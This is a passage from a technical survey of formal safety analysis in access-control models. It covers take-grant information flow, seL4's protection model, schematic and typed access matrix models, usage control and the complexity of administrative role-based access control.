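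Snyder left open how to work out afterwards who must have taken part in a transfer. Conspirators can delete the rights they used, which removes some of the evidence from the graph.

### Information without rights

A person who may not open a document can still learn what is in it if someone reads it out. Take, grant, create and remove do not cover this, because they only change rights. Bishop and Snyder called them de jure rules and added four de facto rules for the movement of information. Each adds an "implicit" read arrow from x to z, which means that information from z can reach x:

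| Rule | Rights needed | Who must act | Everyday picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| post | x can read y; z can write to y | x and z | z leaves a letter in mailbox y, and x reads it |
| pass | y can read z and write to x | y | y copies information from z to x |
| spy | x can read y; y can read z | x and y | x looks over y's shoulder |
| find | z can write to y; y can write to x | y and z | x finds what the others deliver |

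An implicit arrow can take the place of a read right in further de facto steps, so information can flow onward over many steps. But the arrow is not a right, so subjects cannot take or grant it. The model treats every possible flow as having happened because the graph does not record what subjects read or write.

The statement can-know(x, y, G) is true if information from y can reach x by any mixture of the eight rules. Bishop gives a test for it that runs in linear time. There must be a chain of subjects such that

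- the first is x, or can write to x,
- the last is y, or can read y, and
- each subject and the next are joined by a bridge or a "connection".

A connection exists if the earlier subject can read the later one, if the later one can write to the earlier one, or if the earlier one can read a point that the later one can write to. In each case, a subject may first follow take arrows to obtain the right to read or write.

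In one of Bishop's examples, with names added, Ann has g over Joe and can read a mailbox. Lee can write to the mailbox and has t over Sam, who can read Data.

```
Joe <--g-- Ann --read--> Mailbox <--write-- Lee --t--> Sam --read--> Data
```

Joe can never obtain the right to read Data, because only read and write arrows connect Ann's side to Lee's. The information can reach him all the same:

```
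Lee takes (read to Data) from Sam
Ann grants (read to Mailbox) to Joe
Lee posts to Joe through Mailbox
Joe spies on Data using Lee
```

Three subjects act, not including Sam, who had the right at the start. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop extended Snyder's access sets to include what a subject can read and write, and proved that three is the minimum here. He also showed that stealing information never takes more conspirators than stealing the right to read it.

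Bishop's test for stolen information is called can-snoop. It is true if x can steal the right to read y, or if information from y can reach x even though neither y nor anything directly connected to y helps release it. In his office example, Alice may read secret documents in a vault and keeps her vault key locked in her desk. Bobby, the head of building security, has a master key to the desks, so he can copy her key and read the documents. Cathy sits behind Alice and can read over her shoulder while a partition is away for repair.

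Can-know is true for both Bobby and Cathy, but can-snoop is true only for Bobby. Cathy's method works only if Alice reads the documents at her desk, and Bishop counts that as cooperation even though Alice does not know she is being watched. Can-snoop therefore treats careless owners differently from the test for theft, under which Sam's mistake with the folder still counted as theft. Can-know is the safer test for an analyst worried about carelessness.

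### Restricting the rules

Rights spread freely within an island, and users in a real organisation are usually connected somehow, so a plain take-grant graph of the organisation tends to show that almost any right can be shared. Bishop asked in his 1984 doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, whether the model could be applied to real systems. He concluded that it could, but only with the right extensions, and used it to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system.

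One kind of extension restricts the rules. In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop adds a right called "own", which nobody can grant, and lets a subject grant rights over an object only if it owns that object. He also bans take arrows to or from subjects and gives every subject the grant right (g) over every other subject. An owner can then share a right with anyone, but the recipient cannot pass it on, as in Sam's original system.

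Other restrictions aim to make rights move in one direction only. In the plain model, a subject can always reverse an arrow by creating a box. Bishop's modified create rule, which gives creators no take right over new subjects, does not prevent this, although he argues that it stops rights from moving backwards along a grant arrow. The rule still allows take rights over new passive objects, and a passive box works just as well. It would have to withhold those rights too to make grant arrows one-way.

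In an organisation with security levels, people must not read documents from a higher level or write to a lower one, where secrets could leak. Bishop (1981), in *Hierarchical Take-Grant Protection Systems*, developed restricted take and grant rules that keep every later graph secure. *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives a more general version, which drops the read right from new arrows to a higher level and the write right from new arrows to a lower one, but lets other rights cross between levels. Under the ordinary rules, security requires that there be no bridges or connections between levels, which Bishop considers probably too strict.

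A designer can also protect a single resource without changing the rules. For example, a network server might tell users who is logged in but let nobody else read the underlying records. If only the server has rights over the records, and there are no take or grant arrows between the server and anything other than the records, nobody else can ever obtain those rights. Information can leave the records only if the server acts. The graph does not show whether the server's program releases only what it should, so the designer must still check that.

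Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, keep the rules and rank the routes by which rights and information can spread. They assign a weight to each arrow or each use of a rule, add every right and every flow of information that the rules allow, and then find the route with the lowest total weight using a standard shortest-path algorithm. Each subject needs to create only one new object, so the graph at most doubles in size. Adding all the arrows takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of points.

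Assigning costs to the ways information can flow is meant to help an organisation decide which links to monitor when it cannot watch them all. In one example, information can travel between two files by a short route or a longer one. If each spy step costs 1 and each post step costs 2, the short route costs 4 and the longer one 5. If instead each arrow costs 2, except for one on the short route that costs 1,000, the short route costs 3,012 and the longer one 26. The advice about what to monitor depends heavily on costs that the analyst has to estimate.

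Frank and Bishop would have preferred to find the most probable route, but they thought this required solving the longest-path problem, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). If the steps are independent, however, the same shortest-path algorithm can find this route. Weighting each step by the negative logarithm of its probability turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most probable.

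### The seL4 microkernel

Even if every access right inside an island can spread, a system can still be useful as long as its designer decides where the islands end. The designers of seL4 took this approach. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that controls access to the hardware, intended for secure embedded devices. Such a device may run a large, untrusted operating system next to a few critical programs, and the kernel has to keep them apart.

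Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, describe its access control as a variant of take-grant with several changes:

- There is no take rule, so rights spread only through grants.
- Creating something requires a create right, which represents control of unused memory.
- Removal deletes a whole arrow, and a "revoke" operation can delete many at once.
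- The model makes no distinction between subjects and passive objects, and calls both "entities".

Unlike a take-grant subject, an entity can have rights over itself. An entity with g over itself can grant that right to any entity it has g over, and the recipient can then grant rights back. The analysis therefore treats every grant arrow as two-way. This over-approximates, because an entity without g over itself may be unable to reverse an arrow, but Elkaduwe and colleagues expect few false alarms in practice.

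They proved two theorems using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof:

1. If no chain of grant arrows, followed in either direction, connects two existing entities, neither can ever gain the power to give rights to the other.
2. If a subsystem is a group of entities connected by such chains, its members can never gain more authority over an existing entity than the group already has.

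The proof of the first theorem takes about 2,000 lines. The second theorem also covers entities that the subsystem creates later. If the members of a subsystem can at most read and write one outside entity and have no rights over another, they will never gain any further rights over either, however many new entities they create.

As far as Elkaduwe and colleagues knew, this was the first machine-checked proof about a take-grant model. It covers authority, not information, so data may still flow wherever one subsystem can read or write another. It is also about an abstract model, and they only sketched how to link that model to the kernel's code. A reply in the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts* describes the take-grant proofs as a conceptual exploration, disconnected from the rest of the seL4 proofs. *seL4 enforces integrity* gives a separate machine-checked proof that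 sets an upper bound on how authority can change and applies to the kernel's C code.

### Subjects whose behaviour is known

Take-grant analysis assumes that each subject either does everything its rights allow or, if it is passive, does nothing. Spiessens and Van Roy show in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* that this assumption is too crude for programs that protect access by refusing to do certain things.

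Their test case is a pattern called the caretaker. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol, a component of a program, but only for a while. She gives Bob access to a caretaker, which forwards his requests to Carol and returns the replies. When Alice tells the caretaker to stop, Bob can no longer use Carol, provided he never obtained direct access to Carol.

In a take-grant graph, the caretaker must be active because it uses Carol. If Bob has t over the caretaker, he can take its access to Carol. If he has g over the caretaker, he can give it access to himself, and the analysis then assumes that the caretaker will grant him access to Carol. In both cases, the model shows a danger that a correctly written caretaker avoids.

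Spiessens and Van Roy replaced take, grant, read and write with a single right, access, and described what each subject might do with it. A subject may start an exchange or respond to one, may give or receive, and may exchange access rights or data. These choices give eight possible actions. A subject's type is the set of actions it might perform, so there are 2⁸, or 256, types. A transfer requires matching actions from both subjects. For example, Bob can take access from the caretaker only if the caretaker might hand it out when he calls. Spiessens and Van Roy assume that a subject whose behaviour is unknown might perform all eight actions.

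Even this was not enough for the caretaker, which must pass on what Carol gives it without giving away access to Carol. Spiessens and Van Roy therefore added actions for relaying something without otherwise using it. With these, the analysis shows that Bob cannot get direct access to Carol, whatever he does, as long as the caretaker only relays, Carol never gives out access to herself, and Alice does not give Bob access to Carol. From these conditions, a programmer knows which parts of the program to check.

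The question remains decidable when subjects can create new ones. If every subject that can create others has access to itself, and its creations can do nothing that it could not do itself, creation never spreads access or data any further among the original subjects. An analyst can meet these conditions by giving each creator access to itself and adding the possible actions of all its descendants to its own. An algorithm can then compute an over-approximation of the spread without creating any subjects. Spiessens and Van Roy proved this for the version with eight actions. They left the proof for a later version, in which a subject's behaviour can depend on what it has learned, to future work.

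A "safe" result is only as reliable as its assumptions about what each subject will not do. For example, a component that is supposed to return no data may still reveal something by reporting an error. Spiessens and Van Roy therefore recommend assuming that any subject that others can call might both receive and reveal data, unless its programmer has taken specific precautions against this.

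## Typed protection models

Typed protection models give every subject and object a permanent type, such as user, manager or document, and the rules for passing on rights depend on the types involved. They predate the work of Spiessens and Van Roy, who classified subjects by what they might do. Typed models can express policies that take-grant cannot, because the take and grant rules treat every right and every recipient alike. Typed models also make safety decidable for many policies that need commands with two or more tests in the HRU model.

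### The Schematic Protection Model

In *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988), Sandhu divided a protection system into a scheme, which an administrator writes once in terms of types, and tickets, which subjects gain as the system runs. A ticket is a right over one particular thing, such as read over a file called Plan. Subjects can pass on only tickets that carry a copy flag, like the one in Lampson's rules. Control rights, such as take and grant, affect where tickets can go, unlike inert rights, such as read and write. Objects hold no tickets, so a directory, which does hold them, counts as a passive subject.

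A ticket can pass from subject A to subject B if three conditions hold:

1. A holds the ticket with the copy flag.
2. There is a link from A to B. A formula called a link predicate defines the link, using only control tickets that A and B hold for themselves or each other. In take-grant, for example, the link exists if A has g over B or B has t over A.
3. The filter function for that link allows tickets of this type to pass from A's type to B's type.

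One of Sandhu's examples is a department that shows internal documents to outsiders only with approval. The subject types are junior, senior, head and outsider. There is one control right, broadcast, and a subject that holds a broadcast ticket for itself has a link to everyone. The filter function is:

| From | To | Tickets that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| head | outsider | read, for an internal document |
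| senior | outsider | read, for an internal document |
| head | senior | broadcast, for a senior |
| any other pair | | none |

A scheme can also let subjects of a given type obtain certain tickets on demand. Here, everyone in the department can demand read over any internal document, and seniors and heads get it with the copy flag. Heads can also demand broadcast. A senior cannot show a document to an outsider until a head passes them a broadcast ticket, and a junior can never gain the ability to do so. Outsiders cannot pass a document on, because their tickets come without the copy flag.

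Like can-share, the analysis assumes that everyone cooperates, so the result is that any outsider could read any document. An analyst who trusts the heads not to use their powers can delete the two rows that begin with "head". Because the heads stay in the system with all their tickets, this avoids the problem with deleting trusted subjects from the matrix.

The scheme also lists which types can create which others. For each such pair, a create rule fixes the tickets that the parent and child receive. These tickets can grant rights only over the parent or the child.

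### Acyclic creation and attenuation

The creation rules form a graph with an arrow from each type to every type it can create. The first graph below is acyclic. In the second, juniors can also create heads, which makes a cycle:

```
acyclic:  head --> senior --> junior --> document

cyclic:   head --> senior --> junior --> document
           ^                    |
           +--------------------+
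```

In the first graph, a chain of creations starting from a head ends after three steps. In the second, it can go on forever, and the undecidability proofs rely on such endless chains. For example, every letter in the tile construction for monotonic systems is a subject. If each letter in a string needed a new type, the number of types would limit the string's length.

Sandhu allows one kind of cycle, a loop, in which a subject creates another of its own type, as when a process starts a second process. Since loops also permit endless chains, the create rule for a loop must be attenuating, which means that

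1. the child receives no ticket that its parent does not also receive, and
2. whenever the parent receives a ticket for the child, it receives the matching ticket for itself.

The first condition rules out a child that starts with more power than its parent. The letters in the tile construction violate it, because a new letter gets prev over the letter before it, but that earlier letter doesn't get prev over itself. The second condition rules out a child that others can reach in ways they cannot reach its parent. Suppose Ann creates Bea and receives a copiable grant ticket for Bea but none for herself. Ann may then be able to give Joe the means to send tickets to Bea, although nobody can give him the means to send them to Ann.

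With both conditions in place, a parent can stand in for all its descendants of its own type. This gives a test for safety in acyclic attenuating schemes:

1. Every subject creates one child of each other type that it can create. The children do the same, until nothing is left to create.
2. Every subject that can create its own type creates one such child, so that it receives the tickets the create rule gives to parents.
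3. The subjects copy and demand tickets until nothing changes.

Sandhu proved that the final state shows everything the original subjects could ever obtain. One child of each type is enough because the same rules apply to all children of the same parent and type.

Suppose heads, seniors and juniors can each create documents and subjects of their own type or any lower rank. One head then becomes 12 subjects and documents. Each starting subject adds a fixed number of others, so the running time is polynomial in the number of starting subjects, but it can be exponential in the number of types. With 20 types, each able to create all the later ones, a single subject of the first type becomes 2¹⁹, or 524,288, subjects and objects.

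Sandhu conjectured in 1988 that safety is undecidable for schemes in general and later proved it for schemes with arbitrary cycles. He also conjectured that most schemes of practical interest have an acyclic attenuating form. He based this on his failure to construct a realistic scheme without such a form, which is weak evidence if he tried only a narrow range of schemes.

### Children with more than one parent

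In the schematic model, each new subject has a single parent. In *Extending the creation operation in the Schematic Protection Model*, Ammann and Sandhu (1990) argued that an access control model should also allow joint creation, in which several existing subjects create a new one together and the create rule can tie the child to each parent. According to UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), two-parent creation can imitate creation by any number of parents if the designer adds some types and rights, although the two systems may have to start in different states.

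The extended model has the same expressive power as monotonic HRU. Attempts to prove this for the original model had failed. Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu later explained the failure by showing that, in monotonic models, creation by several parents is strictly more powerful than creation by one.

Safety is undecidable for the extended model in general because it is undecidable for monotonic HRU. But it remains decidable for acyclic attenuating schemes, by a proof much like the original one. Harrison and Ruzzo had classified monotonic systems by the number of tests in each command, which leaves most practical policies in the undecidable class. Classifying them instead by which types can create which others puts many of those policies in a decidable class.

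### The Typed Access Matrix

Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, added types directly to HRU commands. Each parameter of a command has a type, and the command runs only with subjects and objects of those types. HRU is the special case with two types, subject and object.

Sandhu illustrates the model with originator control, a military policy under which only the creator of a document may decide who reads it. Suppose Tom creates Plan and lets Dick read it. It is easy to stop Dick from giving Harry the read right, but a malicious program that Dick runs might copy Plan into a new file and share that instead. Sandhu's solution is that Dick never receives the read right himself. He receives cread ("confined read"), which lets him read Plan only through a special subject that can't write or create anything. With some names changed, the commands are:

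```
command CREATE_DOC(u: user, d: document)
    create object d of type document
    enter own into (u, d)
    enter read into (u, d)
    enter write into (u, d)
end

command ALLOW(u: user, friend: user, d: document)
    if    own in (u, d)
    then  enter cread into (friend, d)
end

command CREATE_READER(u: user, d: document, r: reader)
    create subject r of type reader
    enter parent into (u, r)
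    enter child into (r, d)
end

command READ(u: user, d: document, r: reader)
    if    cread in (u, d) and parent in (u, r) and child in (r, d)
    then  enter read into (r, d)
end
```

Sandhu first combined the last two commands into one, which created a reader only if the user had the cread right. He then showed that any monotonic scheme can be rewritten so that its creation commands have no conditions. Dropping the condition is safe here because a reader without the read right is harmless.

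In a typed access matrix, the creation graph has an arrow from each type that must already exist when a command creates something to each type that the command creates. Here the arrows lead from user to document, from user to reader and from document to reader, so the scheme is acyclic. Sandhu's full version has four more commands, which revoke rights or destroy readers and documents. The analysis can leave them out because none of them adds a right to the matrix.

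Suppose the system starts with Tom, Dick, Harry and Plan, and Tom has already given Dick cread. The safety test first runs each creating command once for every choice of parents, starting with the commands whose children serve as parents in later ones. CREATE_DOC adds one document for each user, which makes four documents. CREATE_READER then adds a reader for each pair of user and document, which makes 12 readers. Finally, the test runs ALLOW and READ until nothing changes. The table gives the rights over Plan at the end, first if everyone cooperates and then if Tom runs no more ALLOW commands:

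| Subject | Everyone cooperates | Tom allows nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | own, read, write, cread | own, read, write |
| Dick | cread | cread |
| Harry | cread | – |
| Tom's reader for Plan | child, read | child |
| Dick's reader for Plan | child, read | child, read |
| Harry's reader for Plan | child, read | child |

Harry can never hold read over Plan himself, even if everyone cooperates. His reader can obtain that right, but only if Tom allows it. Dick's reader can't make a copy for Harry, because no reader ever gains write over anything and no command lets a reader create a document. But the policy assumes that Dick, as a person, won't tell Harry what he has read.

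### Three parameters per command

Safety is decidable for all acyclic monotonic schemes in the typed access matrix model, but Sandhu proved that deciding it is NP-hard even when no subjects or objects can be created. The clique command shows why, since it needs a parameter for every vertex in the clique.

Sandhu therefore limited commands to three parameters. With this limit, the safety of acyclic monotonic schemes can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the starting matrix. The commands for originator control already meet the limit.

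In principle, limiting commands to three parameters does not reduce expressive power, since every monotonic scheme has an equivalent that meets the limit. But the equivalent scheme may contain cycles or be much larger, so the translation does not make the NP-hard cases easy. Two parameters would be too few, because a command that creates a child could include only one parent.

The polynomial bound holds for a fixed policy. If any two subjects of one type can jointly create a subject of the next type, 10 starting subjects produce 100 children, 10,000 grandchildren and 100 million great-grandchildren. The analysis can therefore become impractical when the creation graph is deep, even if it has no cycles.

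### Take-grant and Bell–LaPadula as typed schemes

In *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* (1991), Sandhu showed that several older models, including take-grant, are special cases of his schematic model and fall within its acyclic attenuating class.

The obvious translation of take-grant has one type of active subject and a filter function that lets every ticket pass. A subject that creates another gets t and g over the child but not over itself, so the create rule is not attenuating. Sandhu fixes this by giving the subjects in the starting state a different type from those created later. The attenuation rule then does not apply to starting subjects, because they never create subjects of their own type. Created subjects do create their own type, and their create rule gives them t and g over themselves. These extra rights change nothing in the worst case, because a created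 subject's parent could have passed it the same rights. Passive objects form another type, and the filter functions prevent them from taking or granting anything.

The Bell–LaPadula model, which military systems often use, bans reading from a higher security level and writing to a lower one. It also requires permission from the document's owner. Sandhu represents the levels as types and uses filter functions to block any ticket that would break the level rules.

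Two features of Bell–LaPadula make the translation harder. A subject can change its current level, but types are permanent, so Sandhu replaces each subject with a family of subjects, one for each level it may work at. An owner may also decide who reads a document that is too secret for the owner to read. Subjects in the schematic model can pass on only tickets they hold, so Sandhu adds a separate right to be given access, which a subject can exchange for a read ticket if its level is high enough. Subjects create documents and documents create nothing, so the scheme is acyclic and its safety can be decided in polynomial time. Pittelli's earlier HRU version needed commands with several tests, which put it outside HRU's decidable classes.

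Claims that one model includes another depend on what counts as equivalent. Sandhu points out that if only the final access rights have to match, any model with decidable safety can be translated into HRU trivially, because the translator can run the safety test first and build an HRU system that starts with those rights. His own translations also reproduce the individual steps. Tripunitara and Li warn in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* that the definitions in this literature are informal and differ from paper to paper, which makes the claims hard to compare.

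### Rights that disappear

The safety tests for typed models use one subject to represent many, and this can fail if commands delete rights. Ammann and Sandhu give an example in *One-Representative Safety Analysis in the Non-Monotonic Transform Model* (1994). Suppose one user holds the right x over a file and another user of the same type holds y. A command tests for x and then deletes both x and y from whoever runs it. If the first user runs it, the second still has y. A single representative with both rights would lose both, so the analysis could miss something the second user can still do.

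In Ammann and Sandhu's model, users can create objects but not other users. Safety is decidable, but the known method takes time exponential in the number of users. Ammann and Sandhu proved that one stand-in for each type is still enough if each command tests for any right it deletes that could affect a later test, and if no command gives a user a removable right that the user already has. The running time then does not depend on the number of users.

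### Usage control and changing attributes

Usage control models replace permanent types with attributes, whose values can change each time somebody uses a right. For example, a policy may let anonymous visitors read a document ten times, and a counter goes down at each reading. Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce proved in *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models* (2006) that safety is undecidable for such systems in general. They simulated a Turing machine, using one object for each tape cell. Each object's attributes hold the symbol and the machine's state, and one attribute can hold the name of another object, which links the cells.

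Safety is decidable if every attribute has finitely many possible values and no policy creates anything, because the system then has finitely many states. The number of states can still be very large. For example, twenty documents, each with a counter from 0 to 10, have 11²⁰ states, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Zhang and colleagues used the finite case to show that safety is decidable for a standard scheme in which administrators assign users to a fixed set of roles.

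If policies can create objects, their proof needs more than an acyclic creation graph. The graph now has a point for each combination of attribute values, and the absence of cycles limits the number of generations but not the number of children a parent can have. The theorem therefore also requires that each creation change the attributes of both parent and child, and that a parent's attributes never return to a combination from which it has already created something. A music disc with a licence for ten copies meets these conditions, because making a copy lowers the original's counter and the copies have no licence.

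These conditions make the number of objects finite, but it can be much larger than Zhang and colleagues estimated. They put the maximum number of descendants of one object at the square of the number of attribute combinations. Suppose a counter runs from 1 to 10, and each creation raises the parent's counter by one and gives the child the same new value. One subject that starts at 1 can become 512 subjects. Including the empty value, there are 11 combinations, so the estimated maximum is only 121 descendants. Safety is still decidable, but the search can take far longer than the estimate suggests.

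Later work on attributes also relies on finite sets, as in Tan, Davies and colleagues' 2025 analysis of Next Generation Access Control.

However, cycles of creation do not make safety undecidable when there are finitely many attribute values. If policies test only these values, objects with the same values are interchangeable, so an analyst can track the subject and object in the safety question individually and count how many others have each combination of values. Applying a policy lowers some counts and raises others. This system is a Petri net, and a standard algorithm, though sometimes extremely slow, decides whether its counts can reach given minimum values.

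A cycle of creation can make safety undecidable when new subjects or objects can be linked to particular others. Tickets and matrix cells provide such links, so a cycle can produce an endless chain that serves as a Turing machine's tape. Acyclic schemes limit the chain's length, and attenuation makes the extra links in a loop useless. Attributes with finitely many values cannot identify one neighbour among an unlimited number of objects, so no tape can form.

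## Safety analysis of administrative role-based access control

In role-based access control (RBAC), a user's rights depend only on the roles they hold. Each role, such as cashier, has a set of permissions. A role can also include another role. If the cashier role includes the employee role, every cashier also has an employee's permissions.

Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* cites a system at Dresdner Bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. One security officer cannot run a system of that size, so large organisations give many administrators limited power to assign people to roles. The safety question is whether those administrators could, by permitted steps, give someone a role that person should never have.

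### Rules for assigning and revoking roles

The best-known rules come from the ARBAC97 (administrative role-based access control) model. It covers changes to who holds which roles, what permissions each role carries and how roles include one another. Most analyses consider only changes to who holds which roles, because these are the most frequent, and assume that trusted officers make the other changes.

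Two kinds of rule control who holds a role:

- **can_assign(admin, condition, target):** anyone with the role "admin" may give the role "target" to a user who meets the condition. The condition lists roles that the user must hold and roles that the user must lack.
- **can_revoke(admin, target):** anyone with the role "admin" may take the role "target" away from any user.

The rule can_assign(Manager, Engineer and FullTime, ProjectLead) lets managers promote full-time engineers to project lead. *Cree* (Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara) explains that revocation rules have no condition because revocation is considered inherently safe. Revocation is safe only if no rule requires a user to lack a role. A policy may also contain exclusions, such as a ban on being both a cashier and a loan officer.

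User-role reachability is the question of whether administrators can give a particular user a particular role, starting from the current assignments. It is the role-based version of whether Joe could ever get write access to Data. Other questions reduce to it. For example, to find out whether Joe could hold two roles while lacking a third, an analyst can add a new role that only users meeting that condition may receive, then check whether Joe can reach it.

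### A role that must come and go

Suppose Ann holds the role Admin, Joe has no roles, and the policy has four rules:

```
can_assign(Admin, no condition, A)
can_assign(Admin, A, B)
can_assign(Admin, B and not A, C)
can_revoke(Admin, A)
```

Joe can reach C in four steps:

| Step | Joe's roles afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ann assigns A | A |
| Ann assigns B | A, B |
| Ann revokes A | B |
| Ann assigns C | B, C |

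If the policy had no rule for revoking A, Joe could never get C. He needs A to get B, but he would then hold A permanently, and holding A bars him from C.

"Not A" is a negative precondition, and two quick methods of analysis handle it incorrectly. A method that only adds roles stops when Joe has A and B, so it misses C. A method that ignores negative preconditions finds C, but it also wrongly reports C as reachable when nobody can revoke A. A correct method has to consider the order in which Joe gains and loses roles.

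### A finite number of states

The analysis always finishes in principle, because administrators cannot create roles. With n roles, a user has at most 2ⁿ possible sets of roles. In the example, Joe has eight possible sets and can reach six.

ARBAC97 keeps administrative roles separate from ordinary ones, and no assignment or revocation rule can change who holds the administrative roles. Under this restriction, called separate administration, an analyst can ignore the ordinary roles of everyone except the target user, since no rule for changing one user's roles depends on another user's ordinary roles.

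New users in an RBAC system cannot form the endless chains of linked subjects that HRU commands can create, because a role cannot link one user to another.

Some papers nevertheless state that safety in ARBAC97 is undecidable. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues traced this claim to proofs about extended schemes, in which administrators can change the rules and a rule can contain arbitrary commands like those of HRU.

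### What makes reachability hard

Jha and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the features of the policy:

| Features of the policy | Difficulty | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| negative preconditions, or positive ones with exclusions; revocation | PSPACE-complete | the shortest route to a role can be exponentially long |
| the same, without revocation | NP-complete | routes are short, but there can be exponentially many |
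| positive preconditions only, no exclusions | linear time | an extra role never blocks anything |
| no preconditions, with or without exclusions | polynomial time | one assignment is enough |

If all preconditions are positive and there are no exclusions, an algorithm can keep giving the user every role the rules allow until no more can be added. It can ignore revocation, since losing a role never helps the user gain another. If there are no preconditions, a different algorithm revokes as many of the user's roles as it can and then checks whether a single assignment gives the target role without breaking an exclusion. Jha and colleagues note that role assignment in Oracle's database has no preconditions, so this quick test applies there.

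Without revocation, an administrator can assign each role to the user at most once, so a sequence of assignments that reaches the target is never longer than the number of roles and is quick to check. The hard part is choosing which roles to assign, because a wrong assignment cannot be undone.

Jha and colleagues proved this case NP-hard by translating logical formulas into policies. In outline, each variable becomes a role, and holding the role means "true". Administrators give the user any selection of these roles, then a further role that bars the user from receiving more of them, which makes the choice final. Each clause, such as "p, or not q, or s", also becomes a role, which users can receive if their final choice includes p, lacks q or includes s. The target role requires every clause role, so the user can reach it if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula.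 A formula with 30 variables has more than a billion such choices.

Because assigned roles can be revoked, a policy can reuse them, just as HRU systems without creation reuse matrix cells. Jha and colleagues likewise simulated a Turing machine with a limited tape. A single user's roles describe the whole tape, with one role for each pairing of a cell and a symbol, and further roles for the cell under the head. Moving the head takes two revocations and two assignments. Each rule changes only one role, so the proof adds control roles that force these steps to happen in the right order.

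Mono-operational HRU systems also make one change at a time, but detecting a leak in them is only NP-complete because HRU commands cannot test for the absence of a right. Exclusions and negative preconditions both test for the absence of a role, and Jha and colleagues showed that either can replace the other.

Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, also proved reachability PSPACE-complete. They connected it with planning in artificial intelligence, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. According to Jha and colleagues, the 2006 version of that proof needed revocation rules with preconditions, which ARBAC97 does not have. The proof by Jha and colleagues does not need them, so its result is stronger.

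### Policies with few mixed roles

A policy with hundreds of roles can still be easy to analyse. In *Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Stoller, Yang and colleagues looked for features that make a policy hard to analyse but are rare in practice. One is a large number of mixed roles, which are roles that some rules require and others forbid.

If no rule forbids a role, holding it can only help, so the algorithm assigns it at the first opportunity and never revokes it. If rules only forbid a role, the algorithm never assigns it. Only mixed roles need a search through different orders of assignment and revocation. In the four-step example, A is the only mixed role.

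With m mixed roles and u users to track, the running time is at most 2^(mu) times a polynomial in the size of the policy. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the time is polynomial once m and u are fixed. Under separate administration u is 1, so for a policy with 50 roles, three of them mixed, the exponential factor is 8 instead of 2⁵⁰.

Many real policies do not separate administrative roles from regular ones. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, Yang, Gofman and colleagues give the example of a university where a department chair can put a faculty member on the admissions committee, whose members can make anyone a student. To find out whether someone could become a student, an analyst must also consider who could join the committee.

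All users may then matter, and u becomes large. Yang and colleagues ran the program by Stoller and colleagues on a university policy with 150 users, and it failed to finish within six hours on four of eight random questions. They reduced the work by grouping equivalent users and treating the target user differently. Other users do not need the target role, so they matter only if they could gain an administrative role that helps the target user.

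Stoller and colleagues also found a condition under which the extra users do not matter. If administrators can assign only administrative roles that rank no higher than their own, a new administrator can do nothing that the one who appointed them could not. This condition is a form of attenuation, and it reduces the problem to the case with separate administration.

### Trusted administrators

Reachability analysis assumes that all administrators cooperate, but an organisation usually trusts some of them. Li and Tripunitara therefore ask, as in their work on discretionary access control, what could happen if a chosen set of trusted users made no changes. These users keep all their roles, and the analysis excludes only the changes they would initiate.

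In one example, Alice is a part-time engineer, Bob is a manager and Carol works in human resources. Managers may make a full-time engineer a project lead, and human resources may make anyone full-time or part-time. If Carol makes Alice full-time, Bob can then make her a project lead. If Carol is trusted, the analysis excludes that change, and Alice cannot become a project lead.

Trusted users sometimes have to make changes. Li and Tripunitara propose that these users first run the analysis on the state that a change would produce, and make the change only if the organisation's security requirements would still hold. Carol can therefore keep doing her job, and is trusted to run this check before each change.

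They also cover questions other than whether someone could gain access:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| simple safety | Is it impossible for Alice to become a project lead? |
| simple availability | Will Bob always have access to the office? |
| bounded safety | Will nobody except Alice and Bob ever be able to edit code? |
| mutual exclusion | Will nobody ever be both full-time and part-time? |
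| liveness | Will there always be at least one manager? |
| containment | Will everyone with access to the office always be an employee? |

Availability matters because an administrator can do harm by revoking a role as well as by assigning one. Li and Tripunitara found polynomial-time methods for all these properties except containment, but only for policies without negative preconditions or exclusions. They studied two classes of policies, one with trusted users but no revocation and one with revocation but no trusted users. Containment is coNP-complete in both, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

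### The link to trust management

Li and Tripunitara obtained these results by translating RBAC policies into a trust-management language. Such languages suit organisations that share resources without a common administrator. Each organisation or person defines its own roles and can refer to roles that others define. For example, a shop could use four kinds of statement to say who gets its discount:

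| Statement | Who gets the discount |
|---|---|
| Shop.discount ← Joe | Joe |
| Shop.discount ← University.student | everyone the university lists as a student |
| Shop.discount ← Shop.partner.student | everyone that any of the shop's partners lists as a student |
| Shop.discount ← University.student ∩ Library.member | students who are also library members |

The shop does not control who counts as a student, so it may want to know how far the discount could spread. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough had already studied this problem. In their approach, an analyst marks the roles to which nobody may add statements and the roles from which nobody may remove them. Untrusted parties can change all other roles freely.

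Adding statements can only add members to a role, so an analyst can answer most questions by examining two extreme cases. The analyst tests safety by assuming that untrusted parties add every statement they can, and availability by assuming that they remove every statement they can.

Containment is harder because a new statement may enlarge both of the roles being compared, so a counterexample can lie between the extremes. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough found that containment can be tested in polynomial time if the language has only the first two kinds of statement in the table. The problem becomes coNP-complete if intersections (∩) are added, and PSPACE-complete if links such as Shop.partner.student are added instead. It is still decidable with both, but the best method they found could take exponential time even if it guessed correctly at every step.

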